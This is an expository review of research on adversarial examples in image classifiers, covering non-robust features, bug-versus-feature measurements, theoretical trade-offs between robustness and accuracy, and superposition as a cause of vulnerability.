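Goh looked for features that are certain to be robust and trained only on those. To find them, Goh trained a robust linear model on CIFAR-10. The model has one feature per class, each a weighted sum of the pixel values. One can calculate exactly how far an attacker can move a weighted sum, so no search is needed. The ten features passed two tests of robustness to attacks within an L2 distance of 0.25. Each feature remained useful for at least one class, and the linear model's answer stayed the same for at least 80% of test images.

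A linear classifier trained on these ten features in the random-label set reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images. One trained on the shifted-label set reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. This would be expected if the robust features still pointed to the original class, so Goh found no leakage in that set and thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy.

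Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but the two numbers come from different datasets. Goh ran the test on CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for the random-label set. Their figure for restricted ImageNet is 87.9%, so Goh probably read the wrong column. With the right figure, the leak looks larger, at 37% of the accuracy instead of 27%. But guessing alone gives 10%, and above that level the robust features explain 13.5 of the 53.3 points, or about a quarter.

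Goh calls the result a weak lower bound, since a deep network could extract more from robust features than ten weighted sums can. When Ilyas and colleagues built the random-label set with an adversarially trained model, the new network reached 25.2% accuracy, which is close to Goh's figure. Perturbations made with such a model should mostly move the robust features it relies on, so this is another rough estimate of how much a network can learn from slight changes to robust features.

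### Learning from plain mistakes

A more basic doubt is whether the perturbations are needed at all. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% accuracy on test images. Wallace then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unmodified images, with the wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test images.

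In another experiment, Wallace trained a small network to read the handwritten digits of MNIST and then ran it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The network could only answer with a digit, so it might label a dress an "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures with these nonsensical labels, recognised 91% of real handwritten digits. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the pictures to match MNIST raised this to 94.5%.

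Wallace concludes that training on mislabelled adversarial examples is a special case of learning from a model's errors, and can therefore be called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that description as long as it meant passing on features.

Another of Wallace's experiments is harder to describe that way. It uses 32 random points in a square, each with a random label, so there is no pattern to learn. A small network memorised all 32. Wallace made adversarial examples for it, kept those that changed its answer, and trained a second network on them with the wrong answers as labels. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 points, where guessing would get about 16. So mislabelled adversarial examples can pass on labels that the first network had only memorised. But memorisation can't explain the CIFAR-10 results, because those networks did better than chance on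 new photographs, whereas Wallace tested the second network on the same 32 points.

Any large set of a network's predictions might be enough to reconstruct the network, including its features, whatever the images contain. Engstrom and colleagues gave two reasons against this. First, although about d + 1 random points are enough to recover a linear classifier in d dimensions, deep networks are far more flexible, and other researchers had failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. The second and better reason is that the labels of Nakkiran's examples also match the first network's predictions, yet a second network trained on those examples learns none of the first network's features. Something about the perturbations that PGD makes must therefore matter.

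Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, have since proved a version of the original result. For sufficiently wide two-layer networks, adversarial perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a second network to learn from them, and that network's predictions agree with those of one trained on clean images with correct labels. Because the theorem holds for any distribution of data, the transfer from one network to the next requires no special kind of pattern in the images, which fits Wallace's reading rather well. Whether the second network classifies new images well depends on whether the first one learned something true about them.

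*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the same experiment geometrically, without assuming that the perturbations contain useful features. In a simplified case, all natural images of cats and guacamole lie on a flat sheet. The network's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, runs close to the sheet, dipping just below it under the cats and rising just above it over the guacamole. The network therefore labels images above the boundary as cats and images below it as guacamole.

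An attack on a cat image pushes it down through the first network's boundary, and the image is then labeled "guacamole". Guacamole images are pushed up through the boundary and labeled "cat". A second network trained on these images must put its own boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamole. This boundary ends up with nearly the same dips and bumps as the first network's, so an unmodified cat image, which lies on the sheet, is again on the "cat" side.

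The model explains success on the shifted labels well. It explains Nakkiran's examples less well, because they cross one network's boundary but not those of ten others trained in the same way. Such examples shouldn't exist if there is only one direction off the sheet and all the boundaries follow the sheet in the same way. To account for them, the model would need many directions off the sheet, some that all networks use in the same way and some that are peculiar to each network. It would then not be so different from a division into shared features and bugs.

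### Useful for which kind of training?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions whether non-robust features should be called "useful". All the experiments so far used supervised learning, in which a network trains on labeled images. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training images of one class. A network will learn to use the mark, even though it isn't a real property of the class. They argue that a truly useful feature should help under many training methods.

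They tested four. One was supervised learning, and the other three use no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture, and the network has to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures.

Li and colleagues rebuilt the robust set and the control set of Ilyas and colleagues. The control set was made with a standard model, so a picture of a truck in it might have the faint pattern and the label of a frog. Li and colleagues trained a network on each set with each method, fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's outputs using the set's labels, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. They divided this accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with ordinary training images, and called the result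 relative usefulness. Their summary score is the lowest of the four values.

On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust features scored 0.307. In the original paper, the two sets had looked about equally good with supervised training alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the robust features scored 0.672 and the non-robust features scored 0.134.

However, the low score might show only that the method learns mostly about the visible object. Training without labels does little to make it encode a faint frog pattern in a picture of a truck, so the linear classifier has to predict "frog" from outputs that mostly describe trucks.

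Li and colleagues also made non-robust datasets with the three other training methods, in one version starting from random noise so that no visible object competed with the patterns. A network trained by contrastive learning on patterns from a contrastive model reached 60.0% accuracy on real images. A supervised network trained on the same patterns reached only 18.7%, even though it also had labels to guide it. This suggests that different training methods depend on different fragile patterns.

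Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet and an Inception network, all trained with labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50s when one was trained with labels and the other by contrastive learning. The separation isn't complete, since examples aimed at the full contrastive objective still lowered classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which only pushed the network's output for the changed image away from its output for the original, lowered it to 33.2%. Attacking the classifier directly lowered it to 0.8%.

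Whether usefulness across training methods is the right standard depends on what one wants to know. Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature by its correlation with the correct label, and no result about contrastive learning can change that correlation. The comparison with a backdoor also fails, because someone has to add the backdoor's mark, while non-robust features help on unaltered photographs. The original explanation of transfer predicts that networks that learn different features will share fewer adversarial examples, so finding this would be consistent with it.

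Li and colleagues do show that these patterns are much less general than the ones people use. In the original sense, a "useful" feature is one that helps a network trained in a particular way on a particular task. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* argues that non-robust features can stop being useful when a model learns to recognise members of a single class. Even a feature that is useful on average does not help on every image. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a group of unmodified test images on which adversarially trained models do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard models on these images.

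### Counting the bugs

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. They compared the attacked network with four others that differ from it only in their random starting weights. They reasoned that all five networks should learn a pattern that is in the data, while a quirk should appear in only one.

For each adversarial example, they average the four networks' outputs for the original image and, separately, for the changed one. They then calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and divide it by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. Suppose an attack makes a model classify a dog as a cat. A result of 1 means the averaged outputs differ as much as they typically do between a real dog and a real cat. A result near 0 means the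 attack barely changed the averaged outputs, so the example is a bug.

Two checks support the measure. Crawford and colleagues first trained networks on examples made by Nakkiran's method, which score low on it. These networks' accuracy on ordinary images was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, against 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained on ordinary PGD examples. The second check suggests that bugs are easily disrupted. After small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to adversarial test images, ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

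The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.05, for networks trained in four ways. Dashes mark budgets the researchers did not report.

| Budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training | Standard training on the robust set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% | – | 27.8% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% | 22.6% |
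| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% | 6.4% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1% | – |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3% | – |

For a standard network, about half of the successful adversarial examples are bugs at 1/255, and almost none are at 8/255. Reversing a feature that all the networks share evidently takes a larger change than exploiting one network's quirk. The pattern was the same on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The shares depend on the cut-off, however. At 1/255, the share of bugs is 23.1% with a cut-off of 0.01 and 64.3% with a cut-off of 0.10. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between bugs and features rather than two separate kinds.

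The shares also leave out failed attacks, which makes the columns hard to compare. At 8/255, an adversarially trained network has a larger share of bugs than a standard one, but it still classifies 61.6% of the images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the standard one. The measure would also count a flaw that comes with the architecture as a feature of the data, because the four extra networks have the same architecture as the attacked one.

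### Sharp minima

Crawford and colleagues also looked at how the loss changes when one moves a short distance from an adversarial example in random directions. The loss changes gently around ordinary images and around examples that use shared features. Around a bug, it forms a sharp minimum. The network gives the attacker's label at that point but stops giving it a short distance away, which explains why a slight rotation undoes most bugs.

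It also suggests a remedy. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method that looks for parameters w at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change to the parameters themselves:

min over w of E[ max over ‖e‖ < r of L(w + e, x, y) ]

This resembles adversarial training, except that it applies the change e to the network instead of the image. Other researchers had observed that SAM makes networks somewhat more robust without lowering ordinary accuracy, and supposed that it encourages them to learn robust features.

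The second column of the table suggests a different reason. With SAM, the share of bugs at 1/255 fell from 51.4% to 9.2%. Crawford and colleagues also measured the smallest change that would alter the features shared by the networks. Its average L2 distance was 0.38 for both standard training and SAM, and 1.61 for adversarial training. SAM therefore removed many of the bugs but left the features as fragile as before.

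Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network without bugs would remain vulnerable as long as it relied on non-robust features. SAM comes close to testing this, and the results are about what one would expect. SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255 and from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255, but accuracy stayed below 1% at 8/255.

### Why the robust training set falls short

The robust set was supposed to contain only features that an adversarially trained model uses. Training on it gives some robustness, but in the replication by Crawford and colleagues, robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The original paper reported 21.85% for an L2 budget of 0.5, which is a much easier test because changing every value by 8/255 moves the input an L2 distance of 1.74.

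Li and colleagues found the same weakness with AutoAttack. At 4/255, a supervised network trained on the robust set was 12.4% accurate. Without random flips and crops of the training images, it was only 4.3% accurate, so the result depended a good deal on ordinary training choices. In a separate test with a different robust set, the contrastive network was 0.23% accurate. Li and colleagues concluded that the so-called robust features aren't robust, and that part of the vulnerability must lie in the models, not the data.

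Crawford and colleagues found that bugs do not explain why a network trained on the robust set is easier to attack than an adversarially trained one. They tested whether the robust set teaches the right features but, unlike adversarial training, does nothing against quirks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, only 6.4% of the successful adversarial examples against the network trained on the robust set were bugs, so the attacks mostly worked through shared features.

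To see which features that network had learned, they used it to build a second robust set by the same procedure as the first. If the network relied on robust features, the new images should have looked like their labels, as the first set's images do. Instead, they mostly looked like the random pictures the procedure had started from, as in the control set. The network still relied on non-robust features, even though its training images were meant to have none. Crawford and colleagues' explanation is that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, so a picture that contains robust features also contains non-robust ones, and standard training can use either.

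This weakens one of the original experiments but doesn't overturn it. Training on the robust set does make networks more robust (42.2% against 3.7% at 3/255), with no change except to the data. But the set still contains non-robust features.

### The attack decides which kind appears

Nakkiran concluded from his experiments that "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how you find them". The later measurements support this and show that the budget matters too. The share of bugs at 8/255 was only 0.1% because ordinary PGD rarely finds them, not because they are rare at that budget. Every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and Nakkiran's attack found a non-transferring example for nearly every image at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features shape the loss during training, so an attack that follows the gradient of the loss tends to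 target those features once the budget is large enough to reverse them.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on an image's pixels with attacks on a network's internal activations. The pixel attacks transferred between classifiers, as usual. The activation attacks were equally effective against the network they were designed for but rarely worked on another. They occasionally transferred when applied to the first layer, where networks may still resemble each other. Allowing larger changes to the activations made these attacks stronger against the original network but did not help them transfer.

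Both sides of the 2019 exchange were right about the examples they had made. Neither kind of adversarial example explains the other, and an estimate of the share that are bugs means little without the attack and budget used to produce it. The exchange did not settle why networks are so easy to fool. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reported in June 2026 that the change needed per pixel shrinks as images get larger, but left open whether the main cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves.

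## Why does ordinary training pick up patterns that people do not use?

The experiments with mislabelled images show that networks learn fragile patterns, but they don't explain why training favours these patterns when sturdier ones are available. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already answered this question for an artificial task simple enough to analyse by hand.

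### Many weak clues

In this task the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature averages 0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other, while its random variation is about thirty times as large. A classifier that used only the sign of one weak feature would be right 51.2% of the time.

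Averaging all 10,000 mostly cancels the random parts. The average is centred on 0.03y, with a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its centre in the wrong direction, so it is right about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so a training method that minimises average error will use the average.

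An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature by that amount away from the correct label. The average of the weak features then centres on −0.03y and predicts the correct label about 0.1% of the time. The change in each weak feature is too small to notice against its normal variation. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so its sign does not change.

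Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this trade-off. If a classifier is right on at least a share 1 − δ of ordinary examples, and the attacker can move each value by at least 2η, then its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

where p is how often the strong feature is right. For p = 0.95 this is 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%.

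Counting examples shows why. Among 1,000 ordinary examples, the strong feature points to the wrong label in about 50, while the weak features as a group still look the way they should. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes about 10 mistakes. Even if all of them fall among those 50 examples, it sides with the strong feature in only a fifth of them. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so the two kinds of feature now disagree in about 950 examples. The classifier can't tell these from the original 50, so it again sides with the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. This time the strong feature is right, and a fifth of 950 is 190, or 19% of the total. (In the other 50 examples, everything points the wrong way.)

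More training data would not help, because the theorem covers every possible classifier, including the most accurate one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training does help for a standard kind of linear classifier when the weak features are slightly stronger. Minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% accuracy without the attack and under 1% with it, while minimising the adversarial loss gives an accuracy of p in both cases. The example also explains why attacks transfer between classifiers. Any classifier trained in the ordinary way on this task will rely on the weak features, so the same shift will fool all of them.

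The example applies to photographs only to the extent that they contain many weak clues that vary independently. Its random parts cancel well because its 10,000 features vary independently, whereas neighbouring pixels usually brighten and darken together. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, however, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label. Training on only the better-correlated pixels made the classifier more robust without any adversarial training, and adding the weaker ones back raised accuracy and lowered robustness. They also suggest that models outscore people on some benchmarks because they use brittle features that people don't respond to.

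### How fragile is a weighted sum?

Goh found a formula that measures the fragility of any linear feature, meaning a weighted sum of the input values. Write a for the weights and s for the standard deviation of the sum a · x, so that f(x) = a · x / s has a variance of one. Under attack, the usefulness of the feature becomes

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / s

The first term is ordinary usefulness. The second is the budget ε times what Goh calls the feature's non-robustness. The symbol ‖a‖* stands for the most that a change of size 1 can move the sum. For an L-infinity budget, it is the total of the weights' absolute values, and for an L2 budget, it is the length of the weight vector.

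In the example above, one weak feature has a usefulness of 0.03 and a non-robustness of 1. Adding up all 10,000 weak features multiplies both numbers by about 32, to 0.95 and 31.6. With ε = 0.06, the sum's usefulness under attack is 0.95 − 1.90 = −0.95, so it now predicts the wrong answer as well as it predicted the right one before. The strong feature's usefulness falls only from 0.90 to 0.84.

Goh then applied the formula to real images of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. The features were the main directions in which the images vary, from broad differences in brightness to fine-grained patterns. The fine-grained ones were both less useful and less robust than the broad ones, and no single direction stood out as useful but fragile. As in the artificial task, though, Goh could combine many poor features into a useful, fragile one. One way was to take every direction below a chosen level of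 robustness, give each the sign that agrees with the label, and add them up.

The other way is to combine a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. This mixture exposes the flaw in the definition. Suppose the first feature has a usefulness of 0.9 and a non-robustness of 1, and the second has 0 and 40. If the two are uncorrelated and use different pixels, an equal mixture has a usefulness of 0.64 and a non-robustness of 29. At ε = 0.06, its usefulness under attack is −1.1, so it meets the definition. Goh considers finding a concise definition that excludes such mixtures an open problem.

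### Two ways to measure distance

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model in which fragile features are directions in the data rather than separate items. The two classes are bell-shaped clusters centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ, which measures how widely the data spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of x · Σ⁻¹μ. If the directions vary independently, each one's weight is its average divided by its variance, so directions with little random variation get large weights.

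Suppose the classes average +1 and −1 in direction A, with a standard deviation of 1, and +0.1 and −0.1 in direction B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are 1 for A and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for B. The larger weight on B is reasonable because B separates the classes better. Its class averages are two standard deviations from the midpoint, compared with one for A.

An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can move an image by 0.2 in either direction. Measured by the spread of the data, that is a fifth of a standard deviation in A and four standard deviations in B. The classifier responds to distance as the data define it, while the budget limits distance as the attacker's norm defines it, and Ilyas and colleagues prove that in this model vulnerability is exactly the mismatch between the two. They charge the attacker for distance at a rate C instead of setting a fixed limit. The extra loss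 from a direction with variance v is then proportional to

(Cv / (Cv − 1))² − 1

With C = 500, this is 0.004 for direction A and 24 for direction B. For a fixed total variance, the sum over all directions is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction, because the two ways of measuring distance then agree.

They also worked out what adversarial training does here. It learns the correct centres but replaces the covariance with

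½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for equal spread in all directions, and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. When 1/λ is zero the formula gives back Σ. As 1/λ grows, the learned covariance blends with the identity, and the classifier treats the narrow directions as much noisier than they are. With 1/λ = 0.1, chosen only for illustration, the two-direction example works out like this:

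| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned variance of A | 1 | 1.19 |
| Learned variance of B | 0.0025 | 0.117 |
| Weights of A and B | 1 to 40 | about 1 to 1 |
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy under attack, L2 budget 0.2 | 9.0% | 79.3% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy here because it discounts good evidence. Ilyas and colleagues describe it as a way to impose a prior, a preference about which features to learn that doesn't come from the data. Adversarial training also makes the classifier's gradient easier to interpret, because it brings the gradient closer to the line joining the two class centres, which runs almost entirely along A. The angle between the gradient and that line is 83 degrees for the standard classifier and 40 degrees for the adversarially trained one.

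### When accuracy and robustness are compatible

In both of these models, robustness lowers accuracy because the fragile features hold evidence that the robust ones lack. This isn't true of every task. Ilyas and colleagues also constructed a pair of classes that many classifiers can separate perfectly. Training with any standard loss on these classes produces a perfectly accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

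Training can produce a classifier that is vulnerable to attack even when a robust one is available. Suppose we change one number in the first example so that the strong feature is always right. A classifier using that feature alone would be perfect, even under attack. But if all weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its feature's correlation with the label, which is 1 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one. After this step, the classifier is already 99.96% accurate, but nine-tenths of its average score comes from the weak features. Shifting every feature's value by 0.06 reduces its accuracy to 0.4%.

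Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved that an early lead of this kind can determine what a two-layer network learns. They treat an image as a set of patches, a few of which contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ears. The rest contain a weak, non-robust feature, such as a texture that looks like noise to a person. A network could classify the images perfectly with either feature, but it would be robust only if it used the first.

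Early in training, the weight on each feature grows at a rate that depends on the sum of the feature's cubed strengths across the image's patches. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen patches have a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sums are 2³ = 8 and 15 × 1³ = 15, so the weight on the non-robust feature grows faster. Growth also increases with the current size of the weight, so the lead widens. Once the network fits its training images, almost no loss remains to drive further learning, and the weight on the robust feature stays small. The trained network then classifies nearly all new images correctly, but it fails on nearly all of them when an attacker replaces the non-robust feature of one class with that of another. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights, so the attack would transfer to other networks.

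Adversarial training also starts with the non-robust feature. In the simulation, the network first uses it to reach perfect accuracy on ordinary images, while robust accuracy stays at zero. The attack has a budget of 1.2, so it can cancel the non-robust feature, which has strength 1, but not the robust feature, which has strength 2. Once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the attack cancels it and the weight on that feature stops growing. The weight on the robust feature keeps growing, and robust accuracy begins to rise after about 150 rounds of training.

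The result depends heavily on the assumption that weak features are common enough to outweigh the robust one. If the robust patch had a strength of 3, the sums would be 27 and 15, and the robust feature would lead from the start. Li and Li tracked training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN to see which case applies to real images, and found that standard training mostly learned the non-robust features. However, they separated the two kinds of feature with the method Ilyas and colleagues used to make their robust set, which Crawford and colleagues later showed still contains non-robust features. The proofs also cover only two-layer networks and single-step attacks.

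### Why a second network can learn from perturbations

A simplified linear case makes it less surprising that a network trained on mislabelled adversarial images recognises ordinary ones. Suppose a classifier's weights w are the sum of all its training pictures of cats minus the sum of all its pictures of dogs. An attacker adds a little of w to push a picture towards "cat" and subtracts a little to push it towards "dog". Every perturbation is therefore a faint blend of the whole training set, in which the pictures correctly labelled as the target class are added and the others are subtracted.

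Now give each of N pictures a random new label t, equal to +1 or −1, and perturb it towards that label by an amount ε. A second classifier trained in the same way has the weights

Σ t · (x + ε · t · w/‖w‖) = Σ t · x + N · ε · w/‖w‖

because t² = 1. In the first sum, the random signs make the pictures largely cancel, while the second term grows with every picture. With enough pictures the second classifier's weights point in nearly the same direction as the first's. If every label is switched instead of chosen at random, the first sum equals −w, and the second classifier agrees with the first only if N · ε is larger than the length of w. So even in this simple case, whether a model follows the perturbations or the visible pictures depends on the budget.

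Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a result of this form for networks with one hidden layer. The second network's decision boundary splits into a term for the mislabelled images and a term for the perturbations. With random labels and enough data, the perturbation term dominates, except for test images that closely resemble a few of the training images. The same holds for perturbations of only a few pixels, and for perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs. The proof unrealistically assumes that the training images have almost nothing in common with one another and that the limit on perturbation size shrinks as the number of training images grows.

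In their later work on wide two-layer networks, Kumano and colleagues dropped both requirements and used a standard one-step attack. A perturbation is again roughly a weighted sum of all the training images, with more weight on those that resemble the image under attack, and the remainder matters less as the number of input values grows. The second network gives the same answer as the first on a new image if three conditions hold. Two require the image to lie far enough from simplified versions of the two networks' decision boundaries. The third requires these simplified versions to agree about the image. This leaves much of the question open, but Kumano and colleagues show that they do agree when the image's resemblance to the training images points consistently to one class.

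To be this general, the theorem requires very wide networks. The number of hidden units must grow with the square of the number of input values, which for CIFAR-10 is already more than nine million before other factors. In tests on artificial data with 100 input values, though, about 100 hidden units were enough. In networks as wide as the theorem requires, the weights hardly change during training, which researchers call lazy training. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), other researchers proved in 2022 that networks trained this way stay vulnerable to attack, so the theory can't also explain how a network becomes robust. Kumano and colleagues note as a further limit that their perturbations are blends of raw images, whereas attacks on deep networks probably also exploit more abstract features that these networks compute in later layers.

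### More features than dimensions

All these explanations concern patterns in the data. Since 2022, some researchers have looked for a cause in the way networks store features. A layer with n units produces n numbers, so its activations can point in only n mutually perpendicular directions. A network can store more than n features if it lets their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If a_i is the amount of feature i in an input and v_i is its direction, with length 1, then reading off feature j gives

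a_j + Σ over i ≠ j of a_i · (v_i · v_j)

The total interference from the other features stays small on ordinary inputs, because most features are absent and most overlaps are slight. Networks can also learn a threshold that suppresses small readings.

An attacker can make the small terms add up. Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and each pair of directions overlaps by 0.2, about the least possible on average. The attacker raises every feature that overlaps positively with a target feature by 0.05 and lowers every feature that overlaps negatively by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the reading for the target, but all 99 together add 0.99. The network responds almost as if the target feature were present at strength 1, though the attacker hasn't changed that feature.

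The arithmetic is the same as in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, where an attacker makes thousands of tiny contributions add up. But each contribution in that example was real evidence about the label, whereas these come from features that may have nothing to do with the target except that the network stores them in overlapping directions.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes models easier to attack. They used small models that represent 100 features with only 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct all 100. Such a model stores more features when each one is rarely present, so they varied how often features occurred to control the amount of superposition. Across 30 models, those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where models stored features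 in pairs that point in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. It lowered the number of features per dimension, and the average interference between features in a standard model was about twice that in a robust one.

The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps between features matters as well as the total amount of overlap.

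Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so nobody can count them or set the amount of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis had to use a proxy. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths and fitted sparse autoencoders, which are models that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. In a separate test, an ordinary image activated an average of 126 autoencoder features in the last stage, while the same kind of image after a PGD attack activated 351.

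The second finding fits the idea that attacks work by activating many features slightly. The first finding is less conclusive than Gorton and Lewis suggest. They could think of no other reason for the lower reconstruction error, but activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, with or without superposition. They acknowledge that superposition may be just one of several causes in real networks.

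### Which features does adversarial training drop?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network stops storing non-robust features and so has fewer to pack in. To test this, Elimadi used the same small models but set in advance which features were robust, giving 30 of the 100 features a maximum strength of 6.0 and the other 70 a maximum of 0.2. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

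The match is exact, but the test was easy. The attack budget was a tenth of the average size of an input, or roughly 1 with these settings. That is several times the largest value a weak feature can take, so storing such a feature under attack could hardly reduce the error. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means that a feature is faint, not that it predicts a class until an attacker reverses it. Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation and chose the four levels from the range where adversarial training dropped more features than standard training.

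There is also evidence that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features a network stores. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network stores per neuron. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower that number. But when the task was simple and networks had capacity to spare, they became robust by storing more features instead. Perhaps networks drop features when they lack spare capacity.

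### Shared interference and transfer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that correlations in the data determine which features end up close together in a network. Networks trained on similar data should therefore have similar weak points. If each network arranged its overlapping directions arbitrarily, attacks that exploited the overlaps would seldom transfer.

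They built a task in which every input value counts as evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. This lets them check that an attack hasn't changed the correct answer. The network has to pass everything through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. To raise the score of class k over class j, the best small change to the input is proportional to

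Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W turns the input into the activations of the narrow layer, and w_k and w_j are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Values that are evidence for some third class change too, in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with this difference.

PGD found perturbations very close to these. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is not very surprising in a linear network, since PGD follows the gradient that the formula describes. The transfer results are more informative. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in different networks became more alike.

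Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other image sets. They inserted a narrow layer before the final classification in most of these networks, and successful attacks had the structure that the theory predicts. They found signs of the same effect in networks without the narrow layer, because ordinary regularisation had reduced the activations to fewer dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

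### Single-purpose neurons and overlapping directions

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain why adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret, because a network with less superposition can devote each neuron to a single concept. One might infer that a network whose neurons each represent one concept has no superposition, and that interference can't be what makes it vulnerable.

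But interference requires only overlapping directions, and directions can overlap even if every neuron responds to a single feature. When many such neurons feed into a narrower layer, their contributions have to share its dimensions. As Stevinson and colleagues point out, a ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes the scores of 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, so the directions for the classes can't all be perpendicular, however specialised the 512 neurons are. Superposition could therefore still explain adversarial examples even if most neurons in standard networks turned out to respond to a single feature, but the greater interpretability of adversarially trained networks would then need another explanation.

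### One explanation or two?

The data and superposition can each explain a model's vulnerability without the other. The linear classifier of Tsipras and colleagues has no hidden layer and stores nothing in superposition, but a tiny shift in its inputs reverses its answers. In the first small models of Gorton and Lewis, every feature is equally important and there are no labels to predict, yet packing the features more tightly makes the models easier to attack.

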